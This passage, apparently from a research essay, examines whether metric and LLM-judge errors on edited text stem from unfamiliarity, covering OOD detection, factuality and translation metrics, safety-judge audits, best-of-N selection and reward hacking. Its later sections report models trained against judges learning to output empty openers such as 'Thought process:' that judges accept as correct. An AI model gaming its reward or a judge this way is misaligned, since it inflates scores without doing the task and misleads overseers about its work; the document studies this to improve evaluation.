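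The ratio also doesn't always improve on plain likelihood. *Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting the background model's log probability widens the average gap between ordinary and unusual texts only if that model gives higher average log probabilities to the unusual ones, which the method doesn't guarantee. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* adds the practical problem that someone has to identify the background statistics and fit a model to them.

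### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora and colleagues divide unusual texts into two kinds, much as Mukhoti and colleagues divide unusual images. In a background shift, such as a move from film reviews to book reviews, the features that change don't affect the correct label. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label change, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers.

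They compared perplexity with a classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its most likely label. Perplexity detected background shifts better in 11 of 12 pairs of datasets. With one set of film reviews as the reference and Yelp business reviews as the unusual texts, its AUROC was 0.987, against 0.575 for confidence. Confidence detected semantic shifts better. For news stories on topics missing from the training data, its AUROC was 0.789, against 0.602 for perplexity.

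Most benign edits to a summary are background shifts, so the results on whole datasets suggest that perplexity would be the better way to detect them. But perplexity can miss a short addition, as the results for "and true is true" show. It became better at detecting the change when Arora and colleagues added longer passages of unrelated text, from 25 to 200 words.

The accuracy figures are stronger evidence against the objection than the detection figures. The classifier trained on film reviews was right on 93.8 per cent of them and on 94.4 per cent of the Yelp reviews, even though the Yelp reviews were easy to recognise as unusual. An entailment classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1 per cent on its own kind of data to 67.5 per cent on another set, which perplexity detected about as well as the Yelp reviews (AUROC 0.946). Part of that drop may come from different label definitions in the two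 sets. Even so, the two shifts were about equally easy to detect and had very different effects on accuracy.

### The metric's own confidence and internal features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model's uncertainty can't, in general, show whether an input is unfamiliar. If they are right, a defender can't rely on the metric's own uncertainty to test whether manipulated outputs are unusual. A classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog" may label an aeroplane with high confidence, because its training didn't require it to learn how aeroplanes differ from both. It may also be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a cat, even though the a photograph is of a familiar kind.

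One test of confidence as a measure of familiarity used BART, a language model trained on the MNLI dataset, where it labelled 96.3 per cent of test pairs correctly. The confidence cutoff was set to accept 95 per cent of MNLI pairs as familiar. It also accepted 95 to 96 per cent of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, so it could not distinguish SNLI pairs from MNLI pairs. It accepted 83 to 88 per cent of pairs from a third dataset, adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles. High confidence may be reasonable for SNLI, since the task is the same, but then confidence is an estimate of whether the model's label is correct rather than whether the input is familiar.

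MiniCheck's score of 0.98 for "The document discusses" therefore doesn't show that the phrase was in distribution for the model. A score near 0.5 wouldn't have shown that it was out of distribution either, because ordinary summaries with ambiguous claims can get the same score.

The other common approach looks at the numbers inside the network. A neural network represents each text or image as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and an experimenter can measure how far a new embedding lies from those of the reference data. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

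$$\text{MD}(w)=(w-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(w-\mu),$$

where $w$ is the new embedding, $\mu$ is the average of the reference embeddings, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary in each direction. A step in a direction where the reference embeddings hardly vary counts for more than the same step in a direction where they vary a lot.

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its embeddings of dogs were almost the same as its embeddings of cats, and using distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537. Another problem in larger networks is that only some of the numbers in an embedding help to identify any given kind of unusual image. Choosing the most useful numbers for one kind made other kinds harder to detect, so nobody can make the best choice without knowing in advance what the unusual inputs will be.

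Embeddings have worked much better for summaries. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) trained a summariser on BBC articles, gave it articles from other sources, and tried to tell from its summaries whether an article had come from the BBC. The paper's "relative" distance subtracts the Mahalanobis distance to a background collection, made by running the summariser on general web pages. The table gives the AUROC for three measures.

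| Measure of the summary | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Reddit stories | SAMSum dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Entailment score against the source | 0.440 | 0.709 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The score in the second row is itself a factuality metric. It couldn't distinguish summaries of CNN articles from summaries of BBC articles, so a normal factuality score is poor evidence that an output is familiar.

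These results don't contradict Li and colleagues. The embeddings came from a model that writes summaries, which has to learn more about a text than a classifier with three labels. The tests also compared whole collections of documents, and a distance measure that can identify a Reddit story as unusual may not detect one added sentence. Embeddings also failed on one of Ren and colleagues' translation tests. No measure flagged legal texts as unusual, possibly because they shared so many words with the training data.

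All these methods depend on a choice about which differences matter. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If it contains as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is about a hundredth as common as each cat breed, and a model that tracks breeds will rate every dog as far more unusual than any cat. Those ratings don't help someone find animals of other species. Likewise, a model of summaries may rate a rare surname as more unusual than a sentence claiming that the summary is accurate, although the objector is concerned only with the second.

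### Plotting error against distance

The experimenter first has to choose reference texts from the distribution the objection concerns, whether that is training, validation or use. These texts should match the altered outputs in length and type of source, and the experimenter should set some aside to see how much ordinary outputs vary. The reference texts should include failed outputs, because removing them would make filler look more unusual than it is. For example, Ren and colleagues' summariser often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", which is about as uninformative as a filler phrase.

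The experimenter should report at least two distances that work differently. Conditional perplexity and the relative Mahalanobis distance are a sensible pair, and the share of repeated phrases is easy to add. The perplexity model shouldn't be related to the system that wrote the outputs. He and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 model gave a perplexity of 21.1 to text from its own fine-tuned version and 24.4 to text from a larger version. An unrelated model gave 24.2 and 17.2, which reversed the order. Similarly, paraphrases by GPT-4 could look familiar to one model and unusual to another. Since the distances have different scales, it helps to convert each to a percentile among the reference texts.

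The experimenter can then plot the metric's error against each distance. For benign edits, the error is the size of the change in score. Ren and colleagues made a similar plot for perplexity as a predictor of summary quality. Perplexity's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on dialogues, and it fell steadily as the distance grew. Distance alone had a correlation with quality of only 0.053 on BBC articles, but 0.385 when they pooled all the datasets. Adding the percentile ranks of perplexity and distance raised the pooled figure to 0.415, so the two measures contain different information. This is another reason to report both.

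Filler experiments can spoil such a plot in two ways. When a fixed phrase replaces the whole summary, its ordinary perplexity is the same for every document, so 500 documents give one position on the horizontal axis. The experimenter needs many different phrases, or a distance that takes the source into account. When the phrase comes at the end of a summary, length can create a false trend. Filler makes up a larger share of a short summary, so it raises the perplexity more and, if the metric averages over sentences, also changes the score more. Error would then rise with distance even if unfamiliarity had no effect on the metric, so the experimenter should compare only summaries with the same number of sentences.

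| Result | Bearing on the objection |
|---|---|
| The altered outputs fall within the range of ordinary ones on every distance, and the errors are large | The objection has no support unless someone can name another distance and explain why it matters |
| The altered outputs are far away, and error grows steadily with distance across many kinds of edit | Unfamiliarity is a plausible cause, and the plot suggests where a scope statement should draw its limit |
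| The altered outputs are far away, but equally distant edits have very different errors | Something more specific than unfamiliarity is responsible |
| The distances disagree | The objector has to say in what respect the outputs are unusual, and why that would affect this metric |

Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment already contains two edits that could produce the third result. The platitude about "understanding complex topics" lowered scores on every metric, while "The document discusses" raised them on four. If the two turned out to be about equally far from ordinary summaries, distance alone couldn't explain their different effects.

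## Comparing with errors on text nobody manipulated

When a metric scores a padded summary too highly, a critic may blame a shallow cue, such as wording that often appears in accurate summaries, while a defender may blame how unusual the text is. Ordinary summaries can help decide between these explanations. If the metric relies on a cue, it should also make errors on unaltered summaries where that cue is misleading. For example, a summary might copy nearly all its words from the source but get a date wrong. If the unusual text is the whole explanation, misleading cues shouldn't affect the scores of ordinary summaries.

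To check this, an experimenter needs real outputs with human labels. Let $z=1$ if an output contains the cue and $z=0$ if it doesn't, and let $s$ be the human label. The quantity of interest is the gap in the metric's score $F$ between outputs with the same label:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[F \mid z=1, s] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid z=0, s].$$

The comparison must hold the label fixed, because summaries with the cue may be more accurate. A gap between summaries with and without the cue supports the critic if it is about as large as the effect of the edit, and the defender if it is near zero and measured on enough outputs.

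### Real summaries on which surface features mislead

Ramprasad and Wallace ran a broader version of this test with their small neural network, which predicts human labels from surface features alone. They trained it mainly on summaries by older models and applied it to newer datasets, including dialogues, Reddit posts and clinical notes.

They then sorted the summaries by how well the network did. They labeled the fifth with the least confident predictions, meaning those with probabilities closest to 0.5, "medium". The rest were "easy" if the network's prediction matched the human label and "hard" if it didn't. In a hard summary, the surface features strongly suggest the wrong answer.

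All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and struggled on the hard ones, as measured by AUC (also called AUROC) for ranking supported summaries above unsupported ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply even on the medium summaries, where the other four dropped less. Nobody had edited these texts, so a defender of the metrics can't blame the low scores on an experimenter's edits making the texts strange.

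A metric could still do worse on the hard summaries without using surface features. Some are probably difficult for any reader, such as a near-copy with one wrong digit. Wrong human labels also tend to end up in the hard group. Suppose the network gives the true answer for 75 per cent of summaries, and annotators mislabel 8 per cent at random. Ignoring confidence, about 21 per cent of the labels will be wrong where the network and the label disagree, but only 3 per cent where they agree. A perfect metric would then appear right on 97 per cent of the easy summaries and 79 per cent of the hard ones.

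Fresh annotators could relabel a sample of the hard summaries to measure this effect. The size of the drop also helps identify its cause. Difficulty and a moderate number of bad labels push AUC towards 0.5, the value for guessing. A metric's AUC falls well below 0.5 only if the metric ranks unsupported summaries above supported ones fairly consistently, as it would if it relied on the misleading features. Ramprasad and Wallace conclude only that the metrics may be relying on superficial cues, which is about as much as a drop in AUC can show.

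An 8 per cent error rate may be an underestimate. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short hotel descriptions that a language model had written for a travel site. They paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in the descriptions, and only 24 per cent passed the attention checks. Experts at the company reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half.

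Schmidtová and colleagues had about 20 usable judgements for each of a separate set of 120 descriptions, and compared several metrics with the share of people who had found an error. Counting the words that a description shared with its source gave a rank correlation of 0.63. The best entailment model they report gave 0.67, and an older one gave 0.08. As with Durmus and colleagues' density measure, good overall agreement with people doesn't rule out reliance on word overlap, so the experimenter has to look at outputs that are inaccurate despite high overlap or accurate despite low overlap.

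General evidence of errors on ordinary outputs has the same limitation. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six sets of metrics on outputs from 37 language models. The metrics often failed to match human judgements, and GPT-4 did best overall. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether the errors have the same cause as those on padded summaries.

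### Reworded claims and scattered evidence

One such cue is word overlap. On the 11 datasets then in LLM-AggreFact, the five GPT and MiniCheck models that Godbole and Jia tested tended to be too lenient on claims with high overlap and too strict on claims with low overlap. Reliance on overlap could produce both errors, but so could a difference in difficulty, since checking a supported claim with low overlap may require drawing an inference as well as recognizing different wording.

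A manipulation experiment can separate these explanations, because paraphrasing changes the wording but not the inference required. Mujahid and colleagues ran one on Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which Godbole and Jia had also tested. They used expert-written summaries of science fiction stories, summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, and answers drawn from several computer science papers. The table gives average scores before and after two of their seven edits.

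| Metric and material | Original | Paraphrased | Reworded with negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, legal | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| MiniCheck, stories | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| MiniCheck, science | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore, legal | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| AlignScore, stories | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SummaC-Conv, legal | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| UniEval, legal | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed MiniCheck's average scores, so its strictness towards low-overlap claims may come mostly from the inferences they require. Or the original summaries may already have been so far from the source's wording that GPT-4o's paraphrases didn't reduce the overlap much. Reporting the overlap before and after each edit would show whether this happened. Paraphrasing lowered the AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores of the legal summaries, which fits a reliance on wording, but it had little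 effect on the other material.

A metric's errors on natural text matter to users, but their cause is hard to identify because a claim's wording, difficulty and subject all vary together. Editing a claim isolates one feature but may produce text that nobody would write. An experimenter with both kinds of evidence could use each to answer the objection to the other.

The negation results need to be compared with MiniCheck's errors on unedited summaries. Its average score fell by more than half on the legal summaries, far more than in any of the paraphrase results. No person checked the edits, so some may have changed the meaning, and others may be awkward enough for a defender of the metric to call them out of distribution. But ordinary summaries contain many negations too. If MiniCheck also gives low scores to supported claims in which the summariser itself wrote "not", the awkwardness of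 the edits can't be the main cause of the drop.

Godbole and Jia's second result uses unaltered text. Many metrics, like AlignScore, split a long source into pieces and keep each claim's best score across them. If a claim combines a fact from the first page with one from the ninth, there may be no single piece that supports it. To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia split the input to Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can process long documents whole, into 500-token pieces.

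On sources longer than 500 words, the model now called claims supported 6 per cent less often on average. For each claim $c$ and source $d$ with pieces $d^{(k)}$, they also measured how much word overlap the splitting destroyed:

$$\text{R2-diff} = \text{overlap}(d,c) - \max_k \text{overlap}(d^{(k)},c).$$

When no single piece of the source contained all the matching word pairs, more than 10 per cent of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the opposite direction stayed below 5 per cent. Godbole and Jia ran this comparison on only one of their five evaluators, but any metric that splits the source in this way has the same problem.

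Both conditions used the same sources and claims, and only the way the program read them changed, so the usual out-of-distribution objection doesn't apply. Experimenters could use the same approach for other suspected faults.

Mujahid and colleagues also tested the metrics on their unaltered summaries. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences and varied how much surrounding text the metric could read. On the legal summaries, AlignScore's average was 0.36 with no surrounding text, 0.52 with one extra sentence on each side, and 0.64 with two. This 0.28 rise is twice the fall after paraphrasing. SummaC-Conv's average rose only from 0.33 to 0.34. How well a judgment supports a summary doesn't depend on how much of the judgment a metric reads, so at least some of AlignScore's averages must be wrong.

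AlignScore's average for the unedited, expert-written story summaries was only 0.18, and SummaC-Conv's was 0.23. These summaries have no human consistency labels, but experts who had read the stories presumably didn't invent most of what they wrote. If so, the scores were badly wrong before anyone edited the text. A test that reports only the change in score after an edit would miss this, because AlignScore's average for the paraphrased versions was about as low, at 0.16.

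Mujahid and colleagues also found that sentences resembling many parts of the source tended to score lower in legal and story summaries but often scored higher in scientific answers. They interpret this as a sign that the metrics are less reliable on general claims. Without labels, the lower scores could also be correct, since general claims may contain more errors.

### Translation metrics outside their training domain

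Researchers in machine translation have tested the effect of unfamiliar text more directly. Developers build metrics such as COMET by training a general language model on human ratings of translations. Most of those ratings come from WMT, an annual competition that uses much the same kinds of text each time, such as news.

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, collected about 25,000 expert judgements of biomedical translations in 11 language directions. They measured each metric's advantage over simple string-matching metrics such as BLEU, which have no training data. Raw correlations with human judgements aren't directly comparable between news and biomedicine, because they also depend on how good the translations are and how much they vary. Metrics trained on human ratings had a much smaller advantage on biomedical text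 than on news, and sometimes had none. Metrics that used a language model without training on human ratings didn't show the same loss.

Retraining COMET supported the explanation that it had lacked suitable examples. Its correlation with human judgements on biomedical text rose from 0.287 to 0.313 when Zouhar and colleagues added 1,000 biomedical judgements to its training data, and to 0.328 when they added 6,000. Even without these additions, COMET was the best metric on biomedical text in absolute terms, although the text was out of distribution for it.

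Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the biomedical data in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* and disputed the use of BLEU as a neutral baseline. For English to Russian, BLEU beat a trivial method by nearly 20 percentage points on biomedical text but only marginally on news, probably because biomedical translations are more literal. The trained metrics' advantage over BLEU could therefore shrink on biomedical text even if the trained metrics got no worse. For Chinese to English, so many translations were free of errors that no metric consistently beat a method that called every pair a tie.

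Schmidt and colleagues then ran a better-controlled comparison, using the same six translation systems and, for each language pair, the same annotators across three kinds of text: news, documents from the European Medicines Agency, and log entries by shift workers in chemical and pharmaceutical plants. At first, the metrics seemed to perform well across all three. On single passages translated from English to Chinese, the trained metrics' average agreement with people was 0.60 for news and 0.62 for the plant logs.

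Much of this apparent robustness came from noise in the human ratings. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced single ratings with the average of four for English to German, the metrics' agreement with people rose from 0.54 to 0.60 on news, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 on the medical documents. The gap was clearer in rankings of whole systems on the plant logs, where people agreed with one another almost perfectly (reaching 0.96 or more) and the metrics' agreement with people was mostly around 0.8.

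Label quality matters to any argument that a factuality metric's errors are confined to altered text. If each summary has only one noisy label, a metric can seem equally good on familiar and unfamiliar outputs because the labels are too poor to reveal the difference. Schmidt and colleagues recommend comparing the metric's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, which makes this mistake less likely.

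Their results also suggest what errors from unfamiliarity look like. The trained metric xCOMET marks words as errors. On news, 27 per cent of the text it marked was also marked by an annotator, and it found 46 per cent of what annotators had marked. On the plant logs the figures were 23 and 80 per cent, so it marked far too much. The trained metrics' overall scores for the logs were also too low. But another metric, Remedy, scored the logs too high and the medical documents too low. Unfamiliarity can raise or lower scores, so neither a rise nor a fall after an edit can rule it out.

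A reversed ranking is harder to attribute to unfamiliar text. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) examines social media posts, where severe errors often come from translating slang or cultural references word for word. In 29 per cent of all samples, xCOMET gave high scores to translations that people had rated very low. Three metrics gave higher average scores to translations with more severe errors, by 31 per cent in xCOMET's case. The paper attributes this to the metrics rewarding literal wording. If the text were merely unfamiliar, we would expect scores that were noisy or too low overall, and there would be no obvious reason for the worst translations to score higher on all three metrics.

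Informal text was also a problem in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), where COMET and an LLM judge disagreed on 21 to 50 per cent of comparisons for conversations and social media, compared with about 10 per cent for more formal text. Neither gives a human label, so their disagreement shows where to look for errors but not which of the two was wrong.

Unfamiliar text can therefore make a trained metric less accurate, as the objection assumes. But the unfamiliar texts in these studies were medical abstracts, work logs and social media posts that people want to translate.

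### Safety judges on replies that another judge had flagged

Safety researchers use LLM judges to decide whether a model's reply to a harmful request is itself harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn and colleagues argue that developers validate these judges on the wrong material. A judge may agree well with people on a standard test set, then have to score replies that answer adversarial prompts, come from models it has never been tested on, and cover subjects that are harder to assess.

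They collected 6,642 human ratings of replies from four open-weight models to 100 harmful requests, under several kinds of attack. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, and 3 or more counted as harmful. The main comparison used a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Four published judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. The HarmBench judge was right on 45 per cent of one model's replies to unmodified requests and 58 per cent of another's. Moving the threshold didn't help much. For one judge and one model, AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

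To save money, Schwinn and colleagues asked people to rate only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed the plain refusals, which make up most replies to harmful requests and which nearly any judge can recognise. These figures therefore don't mean that the judges are wrong about half of all replies.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies and the first judge flags 100 as harmful. A second judge is right about 55 of the flagged replies and 890 of the other 900. Its accuracy is 94.5 per cent over all the replies but 55 per cent in the audit, which covers only the flagged ones. The lower figure measures how well it sorts replies that a similar program has already flagged. If the two judges share weaknesses, this filtering will make the second one look especially inaccurate. It also excludes any harmful replies that the first judge missed, so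 the audit can't show how common those are.

The lower figure is still the relevant one for counting successful attacks, because an attack gets credit only for flagged replies. Schwinn and colleagues therefore correct the reported success rates by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that people also rate as harmful:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \text{precision}.$$

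If one attack has a reported rate of 80 per cent and a precision of 0.5, its corrected rate is 40 per cent. Another with a reported rate of 60 per cent and a precision of 0.8 has a higher corrected rate, 48 per cent. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. Such a reversal can appear only if precision is measured separately for each attack, because multiplying every rate by the same average precision would leave the order unchanged.

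The correction takes away false positives but doesn't add back anything that the judge missed. That may be acceptable when nearly all unflagged replies are refusals. It would be a mistake for factuality metrics, which often reject supported claims. If a metric accepts a share $r$ of a system's summaries with precision $P$, and a share $M$ of the rejected summaries are in fact supported, the true share of supported summaries is

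$$q = rP + (1-r)M.$$

A metric might accept 90 per cent of the summaries from a system that copies heavily, with a precision of 0.85, while 20 per cent of those it rejects are supported. For a second system, which paraphrases, it might accept 75 per cent with a precision of 0.95, while half of those it rejects are supported. Correcting for precision alone gives an estimated share of supported summaries of 76.5 per cent for the copying system and about 71 per cent for the paraphrasing one. Adding the supported summaries that the metric rejected reverses the order, with 78.5 per cent for the copying system and about 84 per cent for the paraphrasing one. The full correction therefore requires labelling some of the rejected summaries too.

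The audit's evidence on the out-of-distribution objection falls between that of the other studies. No experimenter edited the replies, though an automated search for effective prompts had influenced some of them. Accuracy also varied between models when the requests were unmodified, so ordinary differences in how models write may be enough to cause errors. But because of the filter, we can't compare the audit's accuracy directly with the high agreement that earlier validation studies reported on unfiltered replies. A direct comparison would require people to rate a random sample of all the replies.

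Using a panel of judges in place of human labels wouldn't solve the cost problem, because comparing metrics with one another doesn't expose the errors they share. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Schmidt and colleagues found something similar in translation, where averaging the scores of four metrics brought no meaningful gain in agreement with people.

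### Finding an ordinary counterpart for each edit

The comparison is most convincing when the altered and unaltered outputs test the same cue in the same metric. The evidence so far rarely meets both conditions. For example, Godbole and Jia studied word overlap in GPT and MiniCheck models, while the metrics whose scores fell after paraphrasing were mainly SummaC-Conv and AlignScore. The table lists a possible counterpart in unaltered text for each of four edits.

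| Effect on altered text | Unaltered outputs to compare | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing lowers the score | Supported claims with high and low word overlap | Godbole and Jia found more rejections at low overlap, but difficulty may explain them |
| Negated wording lowers the score | Supported claims with and without a negation | Mujahid and colleagues tested only edited negations; natural ones are common enough to check |
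| Removing a comma from a number lowers the score | Supported claims with numbers written both ways | One striking example from an altered claim; easy to check |
| A filler phrase raises the score | Summaries with the same label that do and don't contain the phrase | Ramprasad and Wallace found their phrases in high-scoring summaries, but those summaries may have deserved their scores |

Filler is the hardest to check, because "The document discusses" followed by a full stop hardly ever occurs in real summaries. Suppose a metric's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 among summaries with the same label. An experimenter would need a little over 30 summaries that contain the phrase, and a much larger group without it, to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.15, about the largest average effect of appended filler. If one summary in 1,000 contains the phrase, finding that many would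 take a random sample of more than 30,000 labelled summaries.

Experimenters can avoid much of the labelling by first searching a large collection of unlabelled outputs for the phrase, then having people label only the matches and a comparison group. They can also search for similar sentences, such as other remarks about the summary itself. If the summaries with these phrases score no higher than others with the same label, the effect of the edit probably depends on the unusual context, which supports the objection. If a search of several hundred thousand outputs finds no matches, the phrase is absent from current use and the comparison is impossible. The practical importance of the error then depends on whether any system is likely to start writing the phrase.

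## Checking whether training or selection would produce such outputs

The outputs that a metric receives depend partly on how people use its scores. They may use them to reward outputs in training, select one of several summaries, or rank systems on a leaderboard. These uses favor the kinds of output that the metric overrates, which then tend to become more common. A kind of text that was out of distribution when the developers validated the metric may therefore be common a year later.

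Whether training or selection would produce filler matters most when a metric is used to rank systems. Filler can't affect the rankings while no system writes it, but a metric that overrates filler gives developers a reason to add it, and training on that metric can reinforce it.

### Keeping the best of many samples

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest case, because nobody trains anything. A model writes N outputs for the same source, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a metric accepts 1 per cent of a model's wrong outputs, and each one passes or fails independently. The chance that at least one of N wrong outputs passes is

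$$1-0.99^N,$$

which is about 10 per cent for N = 10 and 63 per cent for N = 100. A validation study that scored one output per source would have reported 1 per cent.

The higher figures assume that false positives (wrong outputs that pass) are spread evenly over the sources. If every wrong summary of one source in 100 passes and no wrong summary of the others does, the average rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of finding a false positive is also only 1 per cent, however large N is. So 63 per cent is the upper end of the range for N = 100.

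The same calculation applies to filler. A summariser that ends one summary in 1,000 with a filler sentence will produce at least one such summary in about 10 per cent of batches of 100. If the filler adds 0.15 to the score, the program will keep that summary whenever its score without the filler is less than 0.15 below the best of the others.

What share of the accepted outputs is wrong depends on how often the model gets a source right. Let $\alpha$ be the share of correct outputs for a source and $\epsilon$ the share of wrong outputs that pass. If every correct output passes, the share of passing outputs that are wrong is

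$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1 per cent, this share is 1 per cent for a source that the model gets right half the time, and about 50 per cent for one that it gets right once in 100 attempts. Taking more samples doesn't change the share for either source, but it makes the hard source much more likely to yield something that passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on solutions to mathematics problems that an automatic checker had accepted. Human experts judged 28 per cent of the solutions wrong when two attempts were enough to get one accepted, 35 per cent when it took three or four, and 49 per cent when it took five to eight. Two LLM judges put the last figure at only 24 and 13 per cent.

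If the program keeps the highest-scoring output rather than any passing one, overestimation also grows with N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this in robotics, where the top-scoring candidate is increasingly one that the scorer has overestimated. Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same with an LLM judge. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself, without seeing a correct solution. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge chose the best of 16, the difference was 59 points, while the share passing the tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

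*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that larger samples lowered accuracy through over-selection on some datasets but not on others.

### How training makes a rare error common

In reinforcement learning, a model writes outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The updated model then produces high-scoring kinds of output more often, so they get reinforced more often. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to raise its score without improving the property the score is meant to measure.

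*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this process for a fixed checker that accepts all correct outputs and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the checker accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of outputs that are correct is then $p(1-q)$. If training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of correct outputs falls from 45 to 40 per cent, even though the average reward rises by 60 per cent.

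Whether $q$ grows depends on how the model's parameters affect three groups of outputs: correct ones ($G$), wrongly accepted ones ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). Let $\bar s_G$ be the gradient of the log-probability of group $G$, meaning the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest, and likewise for the other groups. Moya and colleagues prove that $q$ grows exactly when

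$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive if a step from rejected towards correct outputs is also a step from correct towards wrongly accepted ones. For example, shorter summaries contain fewer errors, so a step towards accurate summaries might also be a step towards empty ones. The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with $q$, so wrongly accepted outputs can spread faster once they are common. The starting point therefore matters, since the checker cannot reward wrongly accepted outputs that the model never writes.

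Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone. The record contains prompts, outputs and verdicts, and it would look the same whether the accepted outputs were right or wrong. Someone has to check a sample of the accepted outputs by other means.

### A model that learned to answer "Thought process:"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of training producing a seemingly absurd output. The researchers trained a model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. The judge, a larger model called Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and rewarded those it marked as matching. During training the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model's whole response was "Thought Process:" in 94 per cent of cases, and most of the rest were similar openers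 such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 per cent of these responses correct.

Before training, a defender of the judge could fairly have called a response consisting only of "Thought process:" out of distribution. By the end of training, nearly all the responses the judge received were like this, although nobody had tried to fool it and its instructions told it to reject unclear or incomplete solutions.

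The opener was probably easy to produce because many ordinary solutions begin that way, so the model only had to stop early. A summariser could arrive at "The document discusses" in the same way, but it would have to write something new to state that its own summary is accurate.

Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such empty responses to a range of judges. On one set of 6,000 questions from many subjects, the false positive rate for "Thought process:" was 67 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, 28.9 per cent for GPT-4o, 3.4 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and 0.5 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. The rate for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was 11.7 per cent, so larger judges aren't necessarily harder to fool.

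The low figure for Claude 4 didn't hold for mathematics. Claude 4 accepted the same opener on 23.8 per cent of questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, and on 34.4 per cent of those from AIME, a harder competition. GPT-4o accepted it on only 1.5 per cent of the AIME questions. A judge can therefore pass a manipulation test on one kind of material and fail it on another.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes ignore the response, solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the reference answer. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate on school arithmetic from 87.6 per cent to zero. The responses were still empty openers, so their strangeness can't be the whole explanation for the false positives. On a set of general reasoning questions, though, the rate fell only from 62.3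 to 50.1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues also retrained a judge to reject such openers.

This was one training run, and they contrast it with another that didn't collapse. The judges are also well behind today's best models. Zhou's experiments, published a year later, use newer but fairly small models from families including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an exploratory test in which two frontier models were weak at recognising their own wrong programs that had passed a test suite. We can't tell from these results how often a current frontier judge would accept "Thought process:", but anyone who plans to train against one can easily find out by submitting it.

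### Convincing errors

Filters for strange text would catch a model that answers every question with two words. Zhou's training experiment produced errors that are harder to filter. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered arithmetic questions, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. On new questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. The wrong answers it now accepted were neat and rather short, with faulty arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that training on the judge's verdicts inflated the pass rate.

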